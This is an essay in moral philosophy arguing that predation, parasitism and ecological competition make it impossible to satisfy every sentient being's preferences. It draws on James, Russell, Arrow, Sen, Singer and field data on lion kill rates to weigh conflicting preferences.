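# Why the preferences of all sentient beings cannot all be satisfied: predation, parasitism and ecology as an objection to preference-based ethics

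## What preferences are and what preference-based ethics asks

Preference-based ethics is a family of moral views on which it matters in itself whether beings get what they want. It includes a theory of welfare, about what makes a life go well for the one living it, and preference utilitarianism, a theory of right action. Economists and philosophers developed both mostly with humans in mind, but some defenders, most notably the philosopher Peter Singer, extended them to animals. Many animals eat other animals, live inside them as parasites, or have far more young than their habitat can feed, so their preferences conflict. The ecological objection is that if no course of action could satisfy every sentient being's preferences, preference-based ethics may set a goal that nobody could reach.

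### Sentience and preference

In this report, a being is sentient if it can have experiences that feel good or bad to it, such as pleasure or pain. The philosopher Jonathan Birch defines sentience this way in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). By this definition, a being can be sentient without being able to reason or think about its own experiences.

Which animals qualify is partly an open question. Birch counts all adult vertebrates as "sentience candidates", along with octopuses and their relatives, many crabs and related crustaceans, and adult insects. For a candidate, the evidence leaves a realistic possibility of sentience that policy-makers would be irresponsible to ignore. Insect larvae don't meet that standard for now, but Birch lists them as a research priority. The *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, which Birch, Kristin Andrews and Jeff Sebo launched in 2024, similarly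 reports strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates. The evidence for sentience is therefore much stronger for a gazelle than for a maggot.

To have a preference, or desire, is to want the world to be in one state rather than another. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, gives the example of an animal in the rain that would rather be warm and dry. The animal needs no words for this preference and need not think of itself as a creature with a future; a mouse in pain wants the pain to stop. But the definition should not be too broad. A thermostat set to 22.5 degrees also pushes the world towards one state, and few people think we wrong it by opening a window. Tomasik would give the thermostat an extremely tiny weight, and would rather thwart ten million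 thermostats than have one mouse shiver for half a minute. If only sentient beings have preferences that count, the thermostat gets no weight.

### How an animal shows what it wants

The simplest way to find out what an animal prefers is to offer it two things and record which one it goes to, stays with or consumes. In *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals*, Pfefferle, Talbot and colleagues (2025) gave rhesus macaques pairs of bottles containing two of five liquids, which ranged from banana juice to bitter quinine. They offered each of the ten possible pairs twice, swapping the bottles' positions in case the monkeys simply favoured one side. A single pair shows only which liquid a monkey prefers, not by how much, but the researchers could estimate the strength of the preferences from the full set of pairs.

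Results are harder to interpret when animals show no preference. Pfefferle and colleagues mention mice that had strongly preferred almond milk to apple juice in earlier tests, but in a T-shaped maze went to both arms equally often and hardly drank. The mice probably still had a preference that the maze failed to reveal.

To measure how much an animal wants something, researchers make the door to it heavier or the lever stiffer and note the point at which the animal gives up. The biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins reviews such work in *Natural Behaviour Is Not Enough* (2023). Dairy cows, for example, push open heavy gates to reach a rotating brush to rub against, and they will push as much weight for the brush as they would for food after an hour and a half without eating.

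Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough ran a fuller version on sixteen farm-raised mink and published it as *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (2001). Each mink had an ordinary farm cage and seven further compartments. These contained a shallow pool, a second nest, toys, a tunnel, a raised platform or unfamiliar objects, and one was empty as a control. Over six weeks the researchers raised the weight on the entrance doors in steps from nothing to 1.25 kilograms. The mink put the most effort into reaching the pool, pushed heavier doors for it than for anything else, and reduced their visits to it least as the weight increased. The researchers then shut fourteen of the animals out of one resource at a time for a day and measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in their urine. It rose by about 50 per cent when they had no food and by about 34 per cent when they had no pool. It did not rise when they lost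 access to the spare nest or the empty compartment.

The hormone result matters because an animal's effort to get something does not prove that it feels anything. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it. The mink seem to have wanted the pool in more than the behavioural sense, but cortisol is imperfect evidence of this because the animals that became more active without the pool also tended to show larger rises in cortisol.

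Aversion shows up in similar ways. Sheep that an experimenter had restrained with an electric current at the end of a runway approached it more slowly on each trial, and in the end hardly approached at all. Some events, such as being caught, may happen to an animal only once. For those, researchers pair the event with one distinctive place and nothing with another, and see which place the animal avoids afterwards. Dawkins uses capture by a predator to make a related point about welfare: it is entirely natural, and the animal does not want it. (Whether an animal also wants to go on living, beyond wanting to escape, is a separate and disputed matter.)

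Movement towards or away from something is weak evidence by itself, since bacteria swim up chemical gradients and plants grow towards light. Dawkins therefore most trusts tests in which an animal must learn an arbitrary action for a reward, then learn the opposite action when the experimenter reverses the rule. An animal that pushes a lever down for food, and switches to pushing it up when only that works, is pursuing the food rather than just repeating a fixed response.

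An animal's preferences are also specific to that animal and can shift over time. When researchers led dairy cows to a point midway between barn and pasture, the cows chose pasture about two times in three, but they spent more time indoors overall, and much depended on the weather and the time of day.

### Satisfied in fact, or felt as satisfied

A preference is satisfied when what the being wants comes about, and thwarted when it does not. Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2016) that standard versions of the theory do not require the being to know that its desire has been fulfilled or to feel anything. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to be cured. The stranger recovers, but Parfit never hears of it. His desire is satisfied, but he thought it implausible that this made his own life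 go better.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Utilitarianism and the Harm of Killing*, distinguishes objective satisfaction, in which what someone wants actually happens, from subjective satisfaction, in which they believe it has happened. If a fan's team wins but the fan hears that it lost, the fan's desire is satisfied only objectively. If the team loses but the fan hears that it won, the desire is satisfied only subjectively. Carruthers argues that utilitarians should count only subjective satisfaction, partly because counting objective satisfaction would give the wishes of the dead as much weight as those of the living. He also supports his view with an imagined astronaut, Astrid, who leaves Earth for ever, with no radio, wanting her late husband's statue to outlast her. If lightning destroyed the statue, rebuilding it would satisfy her desire objectively, but Carruthers denies that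 it would do her any good.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is an objection to counting only felt satisfaction. This imagined device would give its user a lifetime of whatever experiences the user valued most, all of them illusory. Many people would refuse to plug in because they want, for example, to write a great novel, not just to believe they have written one. This is one of the standard reasons for preferring a desire theory to hedonism, the view that welfare is pleasure and the absence of pain. A desire theorist who counts only felt satisfaction can no longer appeal to that reason. Heathwood describes an intermediate view, on which the wanted thing must really happen and the subject must also be aware of it.

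It may also be unclear exactly what an animal wants. Farmers sometimes put a china egg under a broody hen, and she sits on it contentedly. If she wants to hatch a chick, her preference is thwarted without her knowing, but if she wants only to sit on something smooth and egg-shaped, it is satisfied.

### A theory of welfare and a theory of right action

According to the preference-satisfaction theory of welfare, a being's life goes well to the extent that its preferences are satisfied. Most of the theory's defenders add that stronger preferences count for more. Part of its appeal, as Heathwood describes it, is that it is hard to believe we could benefit someone by giving her things she does not care about and never will. Economists also had a practical reason to favor it, since they can observe choices but not pleasure.

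Defenders disagree about which preferences count. Most exclude desires for something only as a means to something else. If a skier wants snow only for her holiday and then cancels the trip, she gains nothing when it snows. Some count only the desires a person would have if fully informed, which excludes a craving for cherry pie in someone who does not know she has become allergic to cherries. Others count only desires that a person wants to have, in order to exclude an addict's cravings. Heathwood objects that this excludes too much, since animals cannot form desires about their desires and their lives are not worthless as a result.

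The preference theory of welfare concerns one being at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications by itself. When two fans watch their teams play a final, the result is good for one and bad for the other, but nothing follows about what the referee should do. Someone could combine the preference theory with strict individual rights, or with special concern for the worst off.

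Preference utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that best satisfies the preferences of all affected beings. To compare the available acts, one adds up the preferences each would satisfy and subtracts those it would thwart, weighting every preference by its strength. The philosopher R. M. Hare developed the view, and Singer, who had studied under him, defended it through all three editions of *Practical Ethics*. In *Taking Life*, a chapter of the third edition, Singer (2011) accepts that it is a maximizing theory. It therefore applies to helping as well as harming. Carruthers observes that a preference utilitarian must hold that you are obliged to feed a hungry dog if you have nothing better to do with your time and resources.

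### Three things "respect" can mean

Respecting the preferences of all sentient beings could mean three things. It could mean satisfying every preference, so that every being gets everything it wants. It could mean never thwarting a preference, which limits only the agent's own conduct. A woman asleep on her sofa meets this demand even while a fox kills a rabbit in the garden. Or it could mean giving each preference its due weight, which allows some to be outweighed by others.

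In *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, McMahan (2025) quotes Singer's principle from *Practical Ethics* that "an action contrary to the preference of any being is wrong", unless contrary preferences outweigh the one it thwarts. The exception makes this a rule for weighing preferences against each other, although the first half alone sounds like a ban on thwarting anyone.

Suppose Ann and Ben share a bedroom. Ann would like the window open, but Ben has a cold and badly wants it shut. Her preference has a strength of 2 and his a strength of 5. The window is open, and Ben gets up to close it.

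The preferences in the room cannot all be satisfied, because no position of the window gives both Ann and Ben what they want, and leaving it half-open annoys each of them a little. William James and Bertrand Russell both made clashes of this sort central to their ethics. A ban on thwarting anyone would stop Ben from closing the window. It would also have stopped Ann from opening it if it had been shut, so the window would stay as they found it. On Singer's formula Ben may close it, because his preference has a strength of 5 and Ann's has a strength of 2. If two friends join them and side with Ann, each with a strength of 2, the total for fresh air is 6 and closing the window becomes wrong. Ben's cold is no better and he still wants the window shut just as much, but his preference, though given its due weight in both cases, is now outweighed.

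The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in a review of Singer's book that, on this theory, other preferences may outweigh even the desire to live.

The example also makes the large assumption that Ann's 2 and Ben's 5 are on the same scale. If one being's choices among gambles are consistent enough, a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern lets us represent them with a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to each outcome. But any function *au* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero, represents the same choices. Multiplying all of Ann's numbers by ten would therefore make her outweigh Ben without changing anything she does. Tomasik concedes that comparing one being's preferences with another's requires a value judgement that the mathematics does not supply. The weighted doors can likewise show how one mink ranks a pool against a nest, but not how a mink's wish to swim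 compares with a trout's wish to get away.

Predation and parasitism seem to be a problem for these views. A lion and the gazelle it chases want outcomes that cannot both happen, and a parasite that eats living flesh feeds on its host in a way the host would avoid if it could. Ann and Ben could sleep in separate rooms, but many of these animals have no other way to live. Anyone who says that every sentient being's wants count therefore seems bound to accept that some of those wants will always go unsatisfied.

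## The argument that not every preference can be satisfied

William James (1891), in *The Moral Philosopher and the Moral Life*, accepted that some wants will always go unsatisfied, and he built a rule of conduct on that fact. He first imagined a world without life, where nothing could be good or bad because nothing would matter to anyone. He then added one sentient being. Whatever it wants is good for it, and the only problem is that its own wants may conflict. Once there is a second being with different likes and dislikes, the two might want opposite things.

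James called wants "demands". He held that every demand creates some obligation, simply because a being makes it, and that a stronger demand creates a larger one. He asked his readers to explain why nobody ought to satisfy the slightest demand of the weakest creature. The only answer he would accept was that some other creature wants the opposite.

This claim applies to each demand separately, and it doesn't follow that anyone ought to satisfy all of them together. A doctor with one dose of a drug and two patients who need it has a reason to treat each patient, but she can't have a duty to treat both.

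In the best world James could imagine, every being would get what it demanded straight away. He thought such a world would need a different physics, with extra dimensions of time, so that people could spend their money and still grow rich, or go shooting and fishing without hurting the animals. In the actual world, almost every good competes with another for the same space and time. A man can't, for example, give his heart to both Amelia and Henrietta. James concluded that we should satisfy as many demands as we can, and that the best act leaves the "least sum of dissatisfactions".

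Those two formulas can give different answers. Suppose Ann and a friend in the bedroom each want the window open with a strength of 2, and Ben wants it shut with a strength of 5. Ben should leave it open if he goes by the number of demands, because that satisfies two people and disappoints one, but he should close it if he goes by the sum of dissatisfaction, because closing it produces a total of 4 and leaving it open produces 5. James's remark that a desire binds us "to the extent of its amount" suggests that he would have gone by the sum.

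James also described a case that fits badly with either formula. Millions of people could be happy for ever, provided that one lost soul far away lived in lonely torture. He expected us to find it hideous to accept happiness on those terms. A defender of his rule could count our revulsion as one more demand, but if the millions didn't share it, the rule would seem to favour the bargain.

### Russell on desires that fit together

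Russell (1954), in *Human Society in Ethics and Politics*, described the clash more exactly. He defined the good as the satisfaction of desire, and counted one event as better than another if it satisfies more desires or a more intense one. Equally intense desires count equally, whoever has them. He called desires "compossible", a term from Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's account of possible worlds, when a single state of affairs would satisfy them all.

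A cotton grower and a cotton cloth maker who both want to be rich have compossible desires, meaning that both desires can be satisfied together, whereas two rivals who each want to be richer than the other do not. The citizens of a country at war may all want victory, and their desires are compatible with each other but not with the enemy's. One person's desires can also conflict, as when someone wants to get drunk tonight and be at their sharpest tomorrow morning.

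Russell preferred compossible desires, meaning desires that can be satisfied together, as a means to the general good because they allow more desires to be satisfied. He called desires "right" if they are compossible with as many others as possible, and "wrong" if they can only be satisfied by thwarting others. He did not mean that people are to blame for having wrong desires. When two candidates run for president, one has to be disappointed, but neither is wicked for running.

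These labels are awkward for predators. A lion's desire to kill a particular gazelle and the gazelle's desire to escape are both "wrong", because each can be satisfied only by thwarting the other. To tell the two apart, one would have to use the other half of the definition and ask how many further desires each one conflicts with. Over the years, a lion's appetite conflicts with the desires of a great many animals.

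Russell also considered cruelty, where A wants B to suffer. If B does suffer, he thought, the whole situation is bad because it thwarts the desires of B and everyone who wishes B well, but A's satisfaction, taken in isolation, still adds a little good. His example was a madman in an asylum who hates B. Russell thought it might be kind to let him believe that B is in agony. This removes the conflict only if a false belief is enough to satisfy a desire. If B must really suffer for the madman's desire to be satisfied, the two still can't both get what they want, however contented the madman feels.

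Two chapters later, Russell defined a right act as one that aims at "the greatest possible satisfaction of the desires of sentient beings". He admitted that in doing so he was also expressing approval of such acts, an impartial or benevolent unwillingness to rank one man's good above another's equal good, a belief that everyone could hold this view, and a wish that everyone would. He knew of no purely logical argument against someone who would count only the desires of Germans. By the same reasoning, logic alone doesn't require anyone to count the desires of lions. Russell observed that most people treat lions and tigers as obstacles and sheep and cows as useful means.

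Russell soon gave up the theory behind these definitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Moral Philosophy* calls the book's account of moral language "a bit of a mess" and reports that within a month of publication he had returned to emotivism, the view that moral judgements express feelings rather than state facts. The idea of compossible desires doesn't depend on that account, because the meaning of "good" doesn't affect whether two desires can both be satisfied. Perkins (2007), in *Russell's Metaethics*, finds the idea in works Russell published in 1925 and 1927.

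### The argument in numbered premises

The ecological objection needs only a small part of what James and Russell believed. It runs as follows.

1. Nobody has a duty to do something that nobody can do.
2. Some sentient beings have preferences that are not compossible.
3. Anyone who satisfied every preference of every sentient being would have to satisfy those preferences together.
4. So nobody can satisfy every preference of every sentient being.
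5. So nobody has a duty to do so.

The argument is valid, and it refutes the strongest reading of "respecting all preferences", which is giving every being everything it wants, but not the requirement to give each preference its due weight. James and Russell both accepted that preferences clash and went on to recommend as much satisfaction as possible. Preference utilitarianism is a rule for deciding what to do when preferences clash, and it would rarely be needed if they didn't.

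Whether anyone can obey the ban on thwarting others is less obvious. The woman who sleeps while a fox kills a rabbit in her garden obeys it, unless failing to help counts as thwarting. If it does, she can't obey the ban, because she would thwart the rabbit by doing nothing and the fox by chasing it away.

Someone could keep the goal of satisfying every preference as an ideal and drop the claim that it is a duty. Engineers know that less friction is better, even though nobody can build a machine without it. I think this reply is fair, but such an ideal is useful only to someone who can tell which of two imperfect outcomes comes closer to it. Deciding whether an open or a shut window is closer to the ideal means weighing Ann's preference against Ben's, which is what the weighing view already required.

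### How the result depends on the description

One premise of the argument is that some preferences are not compossible. We can treat each preference as a proposition that some being wants to be true, and call these propositions *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ. The preferences are compossible if *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are all true in at least one possible world, which is a complete and consistent way that things could be.

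The definition covers the whole set at once because preferences that are compatible in pairs may still conflict as a group. Suppose Ann wants the window open, Ben wants the heater on, and Carl wants the heater off whenever the window is open. Any two of them can have what they want, but all three can't.

If a lion wants "I eat" to be true and a gazelle wants "I live" to be true, their preferences can both be satisfied, because there is a possible world in which the lion finds a carcass and the gazelle dies of old age. But if the lion wants "I kill this gazelle today" and the gazelle wants "I am alive tonight", no possible world satisfies both. The animals and the chase are the same in both cases, and only the description of what the lion wants has changed.

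The right description depends partly on what the lion wants. This is unclear, much as it was unclear whether the broody hen wanted a chick or just something smooth to sit on. A defender of preference-based ethics will say that a hungry lion wants food, and wants to kill this gazelle only as a means of getting it. Most preference theorists don't count desires for things wanted only as a means. A critic can answer that some predators may want the hunt for its own sake. An experimenter could test this by offering the lion fresh meat and seeing whether it loses interest in the gazelle.

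The argument is too easy to escape if preferences can be redescribed without limit. Saying that Ann and Ben both just want to be comfortable, and that their preferences can therefore both be satisfied, would not help either of them get to sleep. A sensible test is whether the being would accept the substitute. If Ann would be just as happy with a fan, she wanted moving air, but if she would still get up to open the window, she wanted something more specific.

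The broad description also leaves a practical conflict. Even if a lion wants only to eat, it may have to kill because no other food within its reach would keep it alive. It is logically possible for the lion to eat and every gazelle to live, but the lion's body and surroundings may rule this out.

### A conflict that is purely logical

Some preferences conflict regardless of the facts about bodies and food. For example, if Russell's two rivals each want to be richer than the other, no amount of money will satisfy both.

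A stranger case arises when beings have preferences about each other's preferences. Suppose A wants only that B's preference be thwarted, and B wants only that A's preference be satisfied. If A's preference is satisfied, then B's is thwarted, because that is what A wants. But B's preference is also satisfied, because B wants A's to be satisfied. If A's preference is thwarted, then B's is satisfied, because A wants it thwarted and doesn't get that. But B's preference is also thwarted, because B wants A's to be satisfied and it isn't.

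Let *a* mean "A's preference is satisfied" and *b* mean "B's preference is satisfied". A's preference gives *a* = not-*b*, and B's gives *b* = *a*. Together they give *a* = not-*a*, a contradiction. We could say which of the two rivals lost, but here we cannot consistently say whose preference was satisfied, just as we cannot consistently call the sentence "this sentence is false" either true or false.

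The example proves that no theory can guarantee the satisfaction of every preference a mind might have. It has little to do with ecology, though, because a gazelle presumably wants to escape and has no preference about whether the lion is frustrated. A preference theorist could also reply that the two preferences in the example, taken together, have no definite conditions of satisfaction, or could refuse to count hostile preferences such as A's.

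### Logical, biological and practical impossibility

Anyone who claims that two preferences can't both be satisfied has to specify what is held fixed. If only the content of the preferences is fixed, the impossibility is logical. If the way the animals are built is also fixed, it is biological. If present tools, money and knowledge are fixed as well, it is practical.

| Grade | What is held fixed | Example | What could end the conflict |
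|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | Only what the preferences say | A lion wants to kill this gazelle, and the gazelle wants to live | Only a change in what one of them wants |
| Biological | Also how the animals are built | A lion wants to eat, and every animal it could live on wants to stay alive | A different food or a different body |
| Practical | Also present tools, money and knowledge | Ann wants to sleep in cool air and Ben in warm air, and they can afford one bedroom | A second bedroom |

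Each row of the table fixes more facts than the one above it and so leaves fewer possible worlds. Preferences that clash logically therefore also clash biologically and practically, but a practical clash need not be biological or logical. The kind of clash also depends on how the preferences are described. If Ann and Ben care about the window itself rather than the air they sleep in, their preferences clash logically, and a second bedroom won't resolve the clash.

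The biological grade is what makes predation seem different from a quarrel between housemates. A lion is an obligate carnivore, meaning that in nature it can get the nutrients it needs only by eating other animals, and it can't change that by reasoning or bargaining. But facts about bodies and diets are not laws of logic, and people might one day change what predators eat or want.

James attributed every conflict to physics, but his list mixes physically impossible combinations with logically impossible ones. Extra dimensions of time might let a man take his holiday and get ahead with his work. But if "shooting" means hitting live animals, he could not shoot them without hitting them under any laws of physics, nor could two rivals each be richer than the other. James said that a philosopher able to create universes should unhesitatingly create the one in which every demand is satisfied, but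 no such universe is possible if it includes a pair of rivals like Russell's.

The grade of impossibility also affects how much the numbered argument proves. Practical impossibility is enough to show that nobody has a duty to satisfy every preference today. But people may still have a duty to remove a practical obstacle, by saving up for the second bedroom or doing the research. A critic who wants to show that the goal makes no sense needs a logical conflict, and so has to defend the narrow description of what the animals want.

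### Arrow's theorem and Sen's paradox

Two well-known results in economics are easy to confuse with this argument. Both belong to social choice theory, the study of how to turn many individuals' preferences into one collective decision.

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a group could combine its members' rankings of some options into a single ranking. Majority voting doesn't always work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives an example with three people and three options. One person ranks the options A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The group's preferences therefore form a cycle, and no option is best.

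Arrow wanted to know whether any other rule would do better. He set five conditions:

- The rule works for every combination of rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a proper ranking, with ties allowed but no circles.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- There is no dictator whose preferences always prevail.

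He proved that when there are three or more options, no rule meets all five.

Arrow took it for granted that people want different things, and his theorem is about rules for combining their rankings. It neither implies nor follows from the claim that some preferences cannot be satisfied together. If the only possible outcomes are that the lion catches the gazelle or that the gazelle escapes, the two animals' preferences clash completely, but Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because with two options a simple vote that allows ties meets all his conditions. If everyone in a group has the same favourite among three options, they can all have their first choice, but the theorem still holds, because the rule would also have to work for all the other rankings they might have had.

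The economist Amartya Sen described a different problem in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He thought that people should have the final say over some personal matters, such as whether they sleep on their back or their belly, even if a majority would like to decide for them. This can conflict with the principle that the group should prefer whatever everyone prefers, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains.

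Sen imagined two people, Lewd and Prude, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like it to go unread. Prude would most like nobody to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like Lewd to read it. If Lewd has the final say over his own reading, Lewd reading it ranks above nobody reading it. If Prude has the final say over his, nobody reading it ranks above Prude reading it. But both men would rather Prude read it than Lewd, so Prude reading it ranks above Lewd reading it, and the three rankings form a circle.

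Sen's result shows that two attractive principles can't both govern how a planner ranks the outcomes. It wasn't meant to prove that Lewd and Prude can't both have their first choice, which is obvious. The result also relies on each person having a private sphere that the other can leave alone. Predation has no such division, since the lion's meal and the gazelle's death are one event. If each animal had the final say over whether that event happened, their rights would contradict each other directly, even without Sen's other principle.

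### What a maximising rule still needs

Since preferences clash, a preference utilitarian has to add them up, but Arrow's framework doesn't allow this. It uses only rankings and leaves out how strongly anyone prefers one thing to another. Arrow excluded this information because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

The sum doesn't require knowing everything about how well each being is doing. Let *A*(*x*) be Ann's welfare if the window is open and *A*(*y*) her welfare if it is shut, and use *B* for Ben in the same way. Opening the window is better if

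[*A*(*x*) − *A*(*y*)] + [*B*(*x*) − *B*(*y*)] > 0.

Adding a constant to all of Ann's numbers doesn't change the answer, because it cancels out in the subtraction. Multiplying both people's numbers by the same positive amount doesn't change it either. So we can apply the rule without knowing whether Ann's life is better than Ben's overall. But we need to measure their gains and losses in the same units, because rescaling Ann's numbers alone could reverse the answer.

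Sen proved that Arrow's problem remains even if we know exactly how large each individual's gains and losses are on that individual's own scale. Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, quotes his comment that such measurement alone "seems to kill no dragons". The weighted doors used to test mink have the same limit, because they measure the strength of each mink's preferences only on that mink's own scale.

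Theorists disagree about whether every acceptable rule needs comparisons between individuals. Many social choice theorists say that we can escape Arrow's result by dropping his condition that the ranking of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. The Borda count does this by giving each option points for its place on each voter's list and adding them up. Baccelli argues that dropping the condition lets some comparisons between individuals back in. The Borda count seems to support this, since it treats one step up Ann's list as worth the same as one step up Ben's.

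Applying a rule that favours whoever is worst off requires knowing who that is, but not how much anyone stands to gain. A preference utilitarian could put everyone's preferences on a common scale by giving each individual a 0 for the outcome it likes least and a 1 for the outcome it likes most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this may be unfair to people with modest tastes, because someone content with cheap food would count as no better off than someone who is satisfied only by caviar and gets it. Applied across species, the scale would also treat a beetle's strongest preference as equal to a human's, which is a large moral assumption.

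James's advice to satisfy as many demands as possible replaces measuring demands with counting them, but the result depends on how we count. A lion that wants to chase, kill and eat might have three demands or only one. If each animal has one, a lion chasing a gazelle produces a tie, and to break it we would have to measure how much each has at stake.

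## A lion and a gazelle: weighing two opposed preferences

How much a lion and a gazelle each have at stake depends on the period we consider. In a single chase, the lion could lose a meal and the gazelle could lose its life, so the gazelle's preference seems much stronger. But a lion that lost every chase would starve, so a fair comparison has to cover a longer period, in which one lion stays alive and many other animals die.

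Ann's and Ben's preferences about the window had strengths of 2 and 5, but nobody has measured a lion's and a gazelle's preferences on one scale. We can still work out how much more the lion's life would have to count than a gazelle's for the lion's gain from hunting to equal the loss to the gazelles it kills.

### How many animals a lion kills in a year

In *Predator–prey size relationships in an African large-mammal food web*, Owen-Smith and Mills studied what the five main large predators in South Africa's Kruger National Park eat, using almost 50,000 records of carcasses that rangers found over 46 years. They estimated that each lion kills 15 animals a year, or about one every 24 days. To get this figure, they took the 5.8 kilograms of food an adult lioness needs each day, reduced it by a quarter to allow for younger lions, and calculated how many carcasses of the usual mix of prey would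 supply that amount.

This figure covers only hoofed animals more than about a year old, because predators eat the youngest so completely that rangers rarely find remains. A lion that also eats calves needs fewer adults but kills more animals in total. Nearly half of the animals the lions killed were about the size of an impala, an antelope weighing around 40 kilograms, but these supplied only 14 per cent of the lions' food. Larger animals such as wildebeest, zebra and buffalo supplied the rest. A lion that ate only impala-sized animals would need about 40 a year, even if it ate every part of them.

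A study in Kenya, *Resolving a conservation dilemma* (O'Brien, Kinnaird and colleagues, 2018), gives a rough check on the figure of 15. The researchers fitted 21 lionesses with satellite collars and searched places where they had stayed still for at least two hours at night. They found the remains of 768 animals, and estimated that each collared lioness fed on about 28 plains zebras a year. Since plains zebras made up 44 per cent of the remains, each lioness would have fed on about 64 kills of all kinds. But lions share their food. *Lions select larger prey in a Central African protected area* reports an average of 3.6 lions at each kill, and dividing 64 by 3.6 gives about 18 kills per lion. So 15 seems about right, though the agreement with Kruger is partly luck, because the places and methods were different and some of the Kenyan lions may have stolen their meals from hyenas.

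### How the verdict depends on the years each animal loses

Let *k* be the number of animals a lion kills in a year, and *d* the number of further years each of them would otherwise have lived, on average. Suppose also that every year of an animal's life satisfies about as many of its preferences as any other year. Each year of hunting then gives the lion one year of life and costs its prey *k* × *d* years. If *L* is the moral weight of a lion's year and *P* is the moral weight of a prey animal's year, the hunting comes out even when

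*L* = *k* × *d* × *P*.

If *k* is 15 and each victim would have lived another five years, the prey lose 75 years of life for each year the lion lives. A year of the lion's life would then have to count 75 times as much as a year of theirs to balance the loss. If each victim would have lived only one more month, the prey together lose 15 months, and the lion's year needs to count only 1.25 times as much.

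If the two animals' years count equally, the break-even value of *d* is 24 days. This equals the average time between kills because each kill keeps the lion alive for about 24 days, so the exchange is even if the victim loses 24 days. If the lion's year counts ten times as much, the break-even value rises to eight months.

An error in *k* matters much less than an error in *d*. If lions killed ten or twenty animals a year, the ratio of 75 would become 50 or 100, and the lion would still need a very large advantage in moral weight. But changing *d* from five years to one month cuts the ratio by a factor of 60.

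Owen-Smith and Mills don't estimate *d*, but only 6 per cent of the carcasses they recorded belonged to animals that had died of something other than a predator. An impala that escapes a lion will therefore probably be killed later by a leopard, a hyena or another lion, and *d* is the time until that happens. If an adult impala has a one in five chance of dying each year, for example, it has between four and five years left on average. The figure would be lower if lions mostly caught animals that were old, sick or about to starve.

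Lions and impalas are both mammals that feed, mate, rear young and flee from danger, and nothing known about their minds supports counting a lion's year anything like 75 times as much as an impala's. Someone might argue that a lion's life has more in it by drawing on *Better-World Philosophy* (1899), in which the American zoologist J. Howard Moore suggested that a being with more numerous and more intense desires can be both happier and more miserable. Even so, unless most victims had only weeks or months left, a preference utilitarian who counts lost years should conclude that the lion's hunting thwarts more than it satisfies.

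This comparison of two outcomes doesn't imply that the lion, which can't do the calculation, is to blame, and it doesn't settle whether people should try to stop the lion. It also leaves out the fear and pain of the hunt, which would count further against the lion. More importantly, it assumes that the prey wanted the years it lost.

### Whether a gazelle can want to go on living

A gazelle running from a lion wants to get away. It may not want to be alive next spring, because that seems to require an idea of next spring and of itself as existing then. Singer argues that only a self-aware being, one that can see itself as existing over time, can want to go on living. In his view, other conscious beings want things only for the present, such as food or relief from pain. They fall asleep expecting nothing and wake without knowing that they existed before. Killing such a being instantly and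 painlessly therefore goes against none of its preferences. He admits that it is hard to be confident which animals are like this.

If gazelles are like this, the years they lose don't count. But the lion's year may not count either, because a lion might be no better than a gazelle at imagining its future. We would have to compare the lion's hunger with the prey's fear and pain. O'Brien and colleagues cite field studies in which 10 to 28 per cent of lions' attacks succeeded, so 15 kills would take between 54 and 150 attacks. If each attack frightened one animal for ten minutes, the total would be at most 25 hours of fear in a year, plus the pain of 15 deaths. Hunger that returned every few days for a year might well outweigh that.

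The same reasoning makes killing the lion very easy to justify. Shooting it painlessly in its sleep would thwart none of its preferences and would spare its future prey their fear.

McMahan objects that this makes painless killing too easy to justify, and not only for animals. Newborn babies can't think of themselves as having a future either, so a pure preference utilitarian would have no objection to killing them apart from the effects on other people, which McMahan finds highly implausible. Singer accepts that whatever holds for animals must hold for humans at a similar mental level. He imagines a society that breeds clones as organ donors. The clones never develop beyond the mental level of an infant, and live happily until someone kills them painlessly for their organs. Anyone who thinks farmers may kill happy animals because they will breed others to replace them would have to accept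 this too, unless they simply favour their own species.

#### Adding a value that doesn't depend on preferences

One reply is that killing can be bad even when it thwarts no one's preferences, because it prevents future pleasure. Singer took this view in the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, where he allowed that some things have value whether or not anyone prefers them. On this view, killing a happy gazelle would destroy something good, but breeding an equally happy one would make up for it. Singer calls beings for whom this is true "replaceable".

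The reply has a drawback, as Singer acknowledges. Because the theory now has two kinds of value, it has to explain how much pleasure is worth how much preference satisfaction before it can add everything up. It also no longer says that only preferences matter, so a critic could fairly say that the case of painless killing has forced the preference theorist to make a concession.

#### Finding preferences about the future in animals

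Another reply is that many animals do want things that lie in the future. In a comment on Singer's chapter, the philosopher Lori Gruen gives the example of a cow walking to a greener part of the pasture. If someone kills the cow painlessly on the way, it never gets the grass. It had to stay alive to satisfy its desire, even if it has no concept of life or death. Gruen concludes that any being with a desire that takes time to satisfy has an interest in living.

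Singer largely agreed. He cited studies of scrub jays, which appear to anticipate the future, and said he had come to see this ability as a matter of degree. In his view, killing an animal like Gruen's cow would be wrong, but less wrong than killing a being with a clearer and longer view of its own future.

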